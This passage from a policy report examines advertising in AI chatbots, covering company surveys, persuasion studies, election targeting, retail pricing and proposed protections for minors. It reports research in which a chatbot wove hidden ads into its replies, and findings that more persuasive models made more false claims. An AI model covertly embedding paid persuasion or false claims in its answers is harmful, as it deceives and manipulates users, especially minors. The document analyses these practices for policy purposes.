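Kopp also surveyed the AI products of nine companies: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap, xAI, Anthropic and TikTok. For each, she asked whether ads appeared inside the chat and whether the company used chats to target ads elsewhere. She classed seven as "confirmed or likely" to do at least one. The exceptions were Anthropic, which has promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, and TikTok, which has no standalone chatbot.

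The figure of seven combines strong evidence with weak evidence. The practice is well established at five companies:

- OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT.
- Amazon shows labeled sponsored results in its shopping assistant.
- Microsoft shows identifiable ads in Copilot.
- Snap announced chat agents run by advertisers in April 2026. The first, from the credit bureau Experian, steers users toward particular loans and credit cards.
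- Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose ads elsewhere on its apps.

Even among these five, some details are unconfirmed. Snap's ads in chat are confirmed, but Kopp rated it only "likely" that Snap uses conversations with its chatbot, My AI, to target ads. She relied partly on a help page saying that Snap "may" use people's data to personalize ads.

The evidence against xAI is weaker. Kopp found no confirmed ads inside the answers of its chatbot, Grok, and rated the use of Grok chats for targeting as likely, with medium certainty. Elon Musk has said that ads in Grok's answers are coming. When a user asks Grok to solve a problem, he said, "advertising the specific solution would be ideal," according to Tech Policy Press' *Advertising Is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster*. His statements are good evidence that xAI plans to run these ads, but not that it already does. Kopp's sources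 conflict on Google's Gemini. Adweek reported in December 2025 that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini in 2026, and Google denied it.

Kopp disclosed that she used Claude to find and summarize sources, draft and revise text, format the report and translate its summary into Spanish. This is awkward because Anthropic, which makes Claude, comes out best in her survey. She says she read every cited source herself and that the conclusions are her own. The finding about Anthropic is also easy to check, since the company made its promise publicly in February 2026. Kopp also recorded its loophole, Anthropic's statement that it would be transparent if it needed to revisit the policy. A subtler risk, which readers cannot check, is that Claude influenced which sources she saw.

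An ad-free chatbot can still carry marketing. Companies now write web pages so that chatbots will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimization. *GEO* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) found that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40 percent. A brand can therefore influence a recommendation without paying the company that runs the chatbot.

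### Ads in ChatGPT and Meta AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. According to *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the company changed course after internal documents projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes AI companies as following social media companies in selling people's attention, which is close to Chester's thesis.

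OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. In March it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by August 11 it had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how they work. Adults on the free and cheapest paid plans see ads labeled as sponsored and separated from the answer. The system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not conversations. Users can turn off personalization, and those on the free plan can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

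Matching an ad to the current topic is only contextual advertising, but ChatGPT's ads also use past chats, which are a stored history of one person. That is the kind of tracking Chester objects to, though it is ordinary tracking that relies on a record, unlike the recordless kind Kopp emphasizes.

Chester goes further in *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026), the Center for Digital Democracy's press release for Kopp's report. He said that a teenager talking to one of these systems faces a model "optimizing against her as she types," and that every exchange makes the system a little better at selling to the next child.

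That does not match ChatGPT as OpenAI describes it. OpenAI says that ads do not influence the answers, and that during the test it shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. Chester also skips a step in how the system learns. As Kopp explains, the model in many chatbots retains nothing between messages, so the application has to send it the earlier conversation each time. The chatbot can adapt to the girl during the chat, but a company has to feed the results back into its systems before they can affect the next child.

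OpenAI's safeguards depend on the company itself, however. Its age prediction will miss some teenagers, and Kopp notes that nobody outside the company has verified its accuracy. In March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, though some people may not have dismissed an ad because they did not notice it.

Meta AI, by contrast, keeps ads out of the conversation, but Meta uses the conversation to help choose the ads a person sees elsewhere. EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025) describes the plan as covering chatbot interactions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Someone who chats about hiking may later see an ad for boots on Instagram. When it announced the plan, Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads. For users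 it knows to be under 18, it says it bases ads only on age and location.

Chester's thesis fits Meta best. The company has connected a new and more intimate source of information to the targeting system it already had.

### Are the ads more persuasive?

The experiments suggest that conversation makes AI more persuasive, while personal data adds little. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States briefly debate another person or GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, online. In half of the debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after debating it.

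When GPT-4 had those personal facts, the odds that participants moved toward its side were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. This is a change in odds, not the share of people who changed their minds. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 to 161 percent. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. This looks like strong support for Chester, because a few details that any advertiser could buy seemed to make GPT-4 much more persuasive.

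A much larger study found otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, using 707 political issues. Personalization added less than half a point, on average, on a 100-point scale of agreement. Other things mattered much more:

- A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same AI.
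- Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent.
- Changing the model's instructions increased it by up to 27 percent, and the best instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence.

The most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims. This study should be given more weight than the debate experiment because it was far larger and compared AI with and without personalization across many models.

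Neither study involved selling a product. In advertising, much of the value of personal data comes from finding people who already want a product. A runner is more likely than most people to buy running shoes, even if the ad is unpersuasive. Data can therefore be very profitable even if it does little to change anyone's mind, and higher sales do not prove that a company has manipulated people.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati and colleagues, 2025) compared ads written by AI and by people in two tests. In the first, 400 people chose between ads tailored to personality traits, and the AI and human ads did about equally well. In the second, 800 people chose between ads that used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, and they preferred the AI's version 59 percent of the time. Both tests measured which ad people preferred, which does not always predict what they buy.

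Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its replies and tested it on 179 people. The participants struggled to detect the ads, and even preferred the responses that contained hidden ones. This supports Chester's concern about ads that blend into conversation, but it doesn't show how people react to ChatGPT's ads, which are labeled and appear separately from its answers.

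Walmart came closer to the experiment in late 2025, when it began testing paid placements inside the replies of its shopping assistant, Sparky. According to Kopp, Walmart says that Sparky's users place orders about 35 percent larger, but people planning a large order may be more likely to use an assistant.

All of these experiments tested adults. Teenagers may well be easier to persuade, as Chester and Kopp believe, but these results don't establish an effect on teenagers.

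### Elections

Chester made a similar argument about politics before generative AI arrived. In *The Role of Digital Marketing in Political Campaigns*, Chester and Montgomery (2017) described seven commercial techniques that campaigns had adopted by the 2016 US election. These included tracking voters across devices, finding people who resembled known supporters, and targeting by location or emotion. They argued in *The Digital Commercialisation of US Politics* (2019) that the platforms' voluntary reforms after 2016 were inadequate.

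In October 2024, a month before the presidential election, a press release in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Consumer* warned of "vast surveillance" and "manipulative AI-driven ad tactics" on connected TV, which is television streamed over the internet. Connected TV lets companies record what a household watches and show it different ads from those its neighbors see. The release called on federal and California regulators to investigate. A year later, Chester warned that allies of President Trump could gain control of both TikTok and major television networks, and combine their data to influence people's political views. One of those allies, Oracle's chair Larry Ellison, had already helped his son acquire Paramount and CBS. But neither the TikTok transfer nor a purchase of CNN's parent company had happened yet, and Chester was predicting that the data would be combined.

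Chester and Montgomery described well what campaigns can buy. There is much less evidence that microtargeting changes votes. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. The messages were persuasive, but on average those tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than the rest.

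Conversation again looks more persuasive. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies found for ordinary campaign ads. But the participants had agreed to take part, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot.

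The 2026 midterm campaign also shows why AI-made ads should be distinguished from AI-targeted ads. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke a quote the real Schumer had given to a news outlet. AI made the ad, but anyone could watch it online. A campaign can also film an ad with a real candidate and let Meta's AI decide who sees it.

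Chester's warnings about elections are mostly about AI targeting, so a fake video of a politician is poor evidence for them. Targeting is also much harder for outsiders to study. Meta's public library of political ads lists the sponsor, a range for the spending, and the age, gender and location of the people reached, but it does not explain why the system chose those people. ChatGPT is a less likely channel for such targeting for now, because OpenAI says it does not allow ads near political topics.

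## What rules does he want, and what are the objections?

Chester used to accept online advertising as long as companies explained the tracking and asked people first. He now thinks explanations do little, and he wants the government to act against the data collection itself.

In his 2007 interview with MediaPost, Chester said he was "not against advertising" if people had all the information, could refuse, and knew that companies would use their data only for the purposes intended. He wanted a federal policy "requiring opt-ins or disclosures." He said he did not oppose consumerism either, but wanted it to be "conscious." The interviewer told him that many companies said users cared little about tracking, even when the opt-out was easy to find. Chester replied that the companies had never been candid, and that enough people would be horrified once they knew.

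By September 2026 he had lost that confidence. The FTC had proposed disclosure as a remedy for surveillance pricing, and Chester answered that "disclosure doesn't work" and called it "a well-known deceptive practice." He wanted the agency to withdraw its policy statement, open investigations, file complaints under Section 5, and issue rules against the mass use of data to set these prices.

The change was gradual and is still incomplete. The 2016 report on wearables already argued that consent was not enough, but the 2025 letter about Meta's chatbots still asked for an opt-in for adults.

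Chester said that decades of research supported his position on disclosure, but he named no studies. Kopp cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 67 percent of Americans understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data, and 69 percent saw privacy policies as something to get past. The survey is good evidence against long privacy policies, but weaker evidence against a short label beside a price an algorithm has chosen for one shopper.

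Chester's new position also makes his legal task harder. Clear disclosure can cure a deceptive practice, so if he rejects disclosure as a cure, he has to rely mostly on claims of unfairness, which require proof of substantial injury.

### Retail media and personal prices

Chester's main target in the 2026 comment was retail media, the advertising businesses that retailers build on their customers' purchase records. He called it the engine of personalized pricing and cited examples from companies including Walmart, Dollar General, 7-Eleven, Instacart and United Airlines.

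The supermarket chain Kroger, for example, records what a shopper buys when she uses a loyalty account. Its data company, 84.51°, analyzes records from more than 62 million US households and might find that she has stopped buying a certain cereal. The cereal brand can then pay Kroger to send her a digital coupon to "win back households," as the company puts it. According to an earlier article on the Center for Digital Democracy's blog, Kroger can also show her ads when she searches its website, looks through its coupons or visits other companies' sites. Kroger and the brand learn from her next purchase whether the offer worked.

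Two neighbors can therefore pay different prices for the same cereal because only one of them got the coupon. Chester's evidence supports this, but it does not show that Kroger raised the shelf price for anyone, and many shoppers would call the coupon a discount. The neighbor without the coupon is worse off only if Kroger or the brand would otherwise have charged everybody less. Outsiders can't easily find that out because the companies hold the records. This is a good argument for the investigations Chester wants, but the FTC would need their results before it could prove an unfairness case.

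Chester has also asked for rules on who owns the media, a concern that goes back to *Digital Destiny*. During the 2023 Hollywood strikes he urged the Federal Communications Commission to consider structural changes to the ownership of streaming content and distribution. He wanted antitrust regulators to examine how networks and studios pool their data.

### Who would pay for free services?

Berin Szoka of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank, told Chester at an FTC privacy workshop more than a decade ago that the real crisis was how to fund the media, according to Next TV's *Chester Pushes For Under-the-Hood Privacy Check-Up*. Szoka argued that people would not pay for the online content that advertising lets them use for free, so privacy rules that cut advertising revenue would hurt journalism. Chester called this a "false dichotomy" and expected media to rely on a mixture of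 payments and ads.

AI companies now make a similar case. OpenAI says ads help pay for the infrastructure behind its free and cheapest plans, giving more people access to better AI. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a 2026 paper for the industry group Network Advertising Initiative, Snyder doubts that subscriptions and business licenses alone can sustain cheap access for the public.

Chester is right that limiting tracking is different from banning ads. YouTube could still run contextual ads on children's videos after its 2019 settlement. But Szoka was right that there is a tradeoff. If targeted ads earn more than untargeted ones, some publishers will lose money. Chester did not say how much, but his book proposed public funding and industry trusts for news, which could replace some of the lost revenue.

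The major platforms earned nearly $11 billion in advertising revenue from young Americans in 2022, according to a Harvard study that Kopp cites. A ban on all ads to minors would put all of that revenue at risk, while a ban on targeting would risk only the part that contextual ads could not replace. OpenAI would lose little under either ban, since it says it does not show ads to users it believes are under 18.

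### The Meta settlement and the limits of privacy law

In August 2026 Meta settled cases that state attorneys general had brought in 2023 over its treatment of young users. It agreed to pay roughly $17 billion over ten years. It will also block minors' accounts from Instagram overnight, cap their daily use, stop notifications during the school day, and remove "like" counts and plastic surgery filters.

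Kopp welcomed these changes in a CDD statement, but said they dealt with Meta's features and "not the engine that drives them," which is advertising. She calculated that each year's payment would equal about ten days of Meta's profit. Much of the relief depends on Meta correctly identifying which users are minors, and Kopp wanted independent experts to examine the systems it uses to do this.

She somewhat understates the settlement. A cap on daily use does affect the advertising business, because fewer minutes on Instagram mean fewer ads. But none of the terms she described limits how Meta's systems choose or write the remaining ads.

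Kopp thinks privacy law would leave much of this alone too, because it mostly governs records about identifiable people. Kopp describes several gaps:

- California gives people a right to opt out of automated systems that make "significant decisions" about matters such as jobs and loans, but its rules say that advertising is not a significant decision.
- The American Privacy Rights Act, a federal proposal from 2024, was more lenient about data that a company collects from its own users. This favored the largest platforms, which collect the most.
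- Data minimization, which limits companies to the data they need, does little for a child when a model has already learned from millions of other people how to sell to someone like her.

The last gap is the most important to her argument and the most debatable. Shoppers' tastes change, so a company has to keep learning what sells, and strict data minimization for everyone would slow that down. Kopp replies that a trained model keeps the patterns it has learned, and that companies can build such models from synthetic data. She also acknowledges that nobody has established how much any one group's data contributes to a model's abilities. Her argument is therefore a good reason to add rules about what AI systems may do, but not to give up on privacy law. She still wants a comprehensive federal privacy law.

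### Four principles for protecting minors

*The Persuasion Pipeline* proposes four principles for such rules. The principles are Kopp's, and they are narrower than the pricing rules Chester wants because they cover only minors.

**To make commercial influence visible**, a company would have to disclose what its systems are built to maximize, such as time in an app, clicks or completed purchases. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress, would require something similar for the systems that rank posts and search results, but not for advertising systems or chatbots. Kopp's proposal is consistent with Chester's view of disclosure, because she intends the information mainly for regulators and researchers and does not expect children to act on it.

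But if a system learned to press anxious teenagers to buy late at night, the company could truthfully report that the system maximizes purchases without disclosing the tactic. Kopp also wants companies to mark paid influence in a way young people recognize, and thinks the light-gray "Ad" label on Snapchat's chat agents doesn't do this. This requirement would be easier to test, by showing teenagers the label and asking what they noticed.

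**Ban the most harmful capabilities.** Companies would at least have to stop targeting or personalizing ads to minors. Kopp would prefer a ban on all advertising directed at them. She would also prohibit companies from doing the following to minors:

- optimizing a system for persuadability, emotional engagement or measured changes in behavior
- inferring emotions for commercial purposes
- acting on a predicted vulnerability before the user has expressed it
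- measuring whether one attempt at persuasion worked and using the result to improve the next

Some of these bans would be hard to define. Online sellers routinely compare two versions of a page and keep the one that sells more, which is a simple form of the last practice. A chatbot has to recognize that a child is distressed to respond safely, so the law would have to allow that inference for safety but forbid it for sales.

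Kopp's definition of advertising is also very broad. It includes generative engine optimization, so a shoe company that adds statistics to its website so that chatbots will cite it might be advertising to children, even if it doesn't pay a chatbot's owner or know who asked about shoes.

Kopp proposes judging companies by the effects of their systems. Many child-protection laws apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out. Under Kopp's rule, if a system reached minors in disproportionate numbers, the company would have to prove that it had taken adequate steps to prevent the banned practices. She borrows this idea from civil rights law, where statistical evidence of unequal effects can shift the burden of proof to a company. The company would also have to assess harms before and after launch and monitor whom its system reached.

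The word "disproportionate" is a problem because the rule would cover a small game popular with teenagers but could miss a search engine that reaches millions of children along with everyone else. Kopp partly deals with this by proposing that the protections cover any service minors are likely to use.

She also says her approach "removes the age-verification debate," which seems too hopeful. A company cannot measure its young audience, or turn off targeting only for minors, without estimating which users are minors. CDD itself objected in March 2026, with EPIC and Fairplay, to an FTC policy that lets general-audience sites collect personal information from every user, without parental consent, to determine who is a child. A company could instead classify the content, as YouTube does with children's videos, but that works less well for a chatbot, which adults and children use for the same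 things.

The proposed rules would put the burden on companies, which could not use outside behavioral or targeting data in a chatbot's conversations with a minor, or use those conversations to enrich profiles or train targeting systems. Kopp allows no exception for consent, even from a parent, because she thinks neither children nor parents can judge such systems. This is much stricter than COPPA, which accepts parental consent.

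Companies would also have to disclose commercial relationships that influence how they train a model, and allow independent audits. An auditor could use a company's records to check data flows, but commercial influence on a model is much harder to detect. A chatbot may recommend Nike because of a deal or because the web is full of pages about Nike. Comparing its answers before and after a deal would help, if the company kept the older version and gave the auditor access.

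### Are topic-based ads less intrusive?

A ban on all advertising to minors would cover contextual ads, which the industry presents as the gentler alternative. Snyder argues that matching an ad to the topic of a chat is much like placing one beside a web page or a search result. He is more concerned about whether a company turns what someone wrote into a lasting profile that follows them elsewhere. He recommends that companies use the least specific information they can, keep advertising topics only briefly, and give people control over the use of past chats.

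In an article on the Center for Digital Democracy's blog, Kopp argued that contextual advertising can be harmful. Companies now use AI to analyze a page's tone and emotion as well as its subject, so a weight-loss ad could appear beside material about eating disorders without anyone tracking the reader. Some companies also add device data, internet addresses or locations and still call the advertising contextual. Uber, for example, lets advertisers target passengers by destination.

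Snyder is right about privacy, since no insurer or employer can obtain a profile that a company never kept. But as Kopp points out, this does nothing about manipulation. Her point is stronger for chatbots, where the "context" for an ad may be a person's own account of a problem. Snyder himself compares such messages to private email and wants clearer definitions of the sensitive conversations from which OpenAI excludes ads.

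### Free speech

The First Amendment protects truthful advertising, though less strongly than political speech. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts limits on tobacco advertising near schools because they also kept too much advertising from adults. Kopp discusses that case and admits that a ban on advertising to children is the part of her plan most open to challenge. She treats a ban on targeted ads as the legally secure core of the plan and a ban on all ads as a longer-term goal.

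Her other proposals mostly regulate how products work, and she cites two encouraging decisions by a federal appeals court. In 2025 the court upheld California's limits on addictive feeds for minors, treating them as rules about design. In March 2026 it held that a children's privacy law does not restrict speech merely because it covers services that children are likely to use.

The central legal argument may be weaker than Kopp suggests. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. The Court objected that the law singled out marketing, and a ban on inferring emotions only "for commercial purposes" could face the same objection. But children are a more sympathetic group to protect than doctors, and COPPA has limited the use of children's data for decades.

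### COPPA 2.0 and the fight over state laws

The bill closest to CDD's position is COPPA 2.0. In *CDD Urges the House to Promptly Markup HR 7890*, Kopp explained that an earlier House version would have extended COPPA to teenagers up to 16, limited data collection, and banned advertising aimed at individual children or teenagers, even with consent. CDD supported that version even though it allowed contextual advertising, so CDD will accept less than the full ban Kopp now prefers.

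The Senate has passed a version of COPPA 2.0, but Congress was still debating the bill in August 2026, according to Clym's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026). The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The agreement behind that package included privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

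Many senators want platforms to have a duty to design their products with children's safety in mind, but the House left it out. Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that a Senate committee unanimously approved a Kids Online Safety Act in August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences. Bills that have not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

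State law matters more in the meantime, and Kopp addressed her proposals to California first. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, but had not done so by statute as of late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three attempts:

- A December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding.
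- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
- In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power.

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could affect the audits Kopp wants, but the bill exempts protections for minors. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Most of Kopp's plan would probably survive under either version. A state law that gave adults similar protection from AI advertising would be less secure if it required audits of developers.

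### The European comparison

The European Union has already enacted one of CDD's main demands. Its Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, but does not prohibit contextual ads. The ban depends on what the platform knows, which is the kind of test Kopp wants to replace. A standalone chatbot may not count as an online platform, in which case the ban would not apply to it.

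The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. Kopp calls the act the most important conceptual advance anywhere because it regulates what systems do, not only the data they hold. But the bans apply only if the system materially distorts behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A shopping assistant that talked a worried teenager into buying a $20 acne gel would probably not be banned. Kopp also notes that official guidance exempts "lawful persuasion," and she concludes that the act leaves the systems behind AI advertising "essentially untouched."

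In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on another proposed law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would address manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalization. It could cover sales tactics too mild for the AI Act's bans, such as the one used to sell the acne gel.
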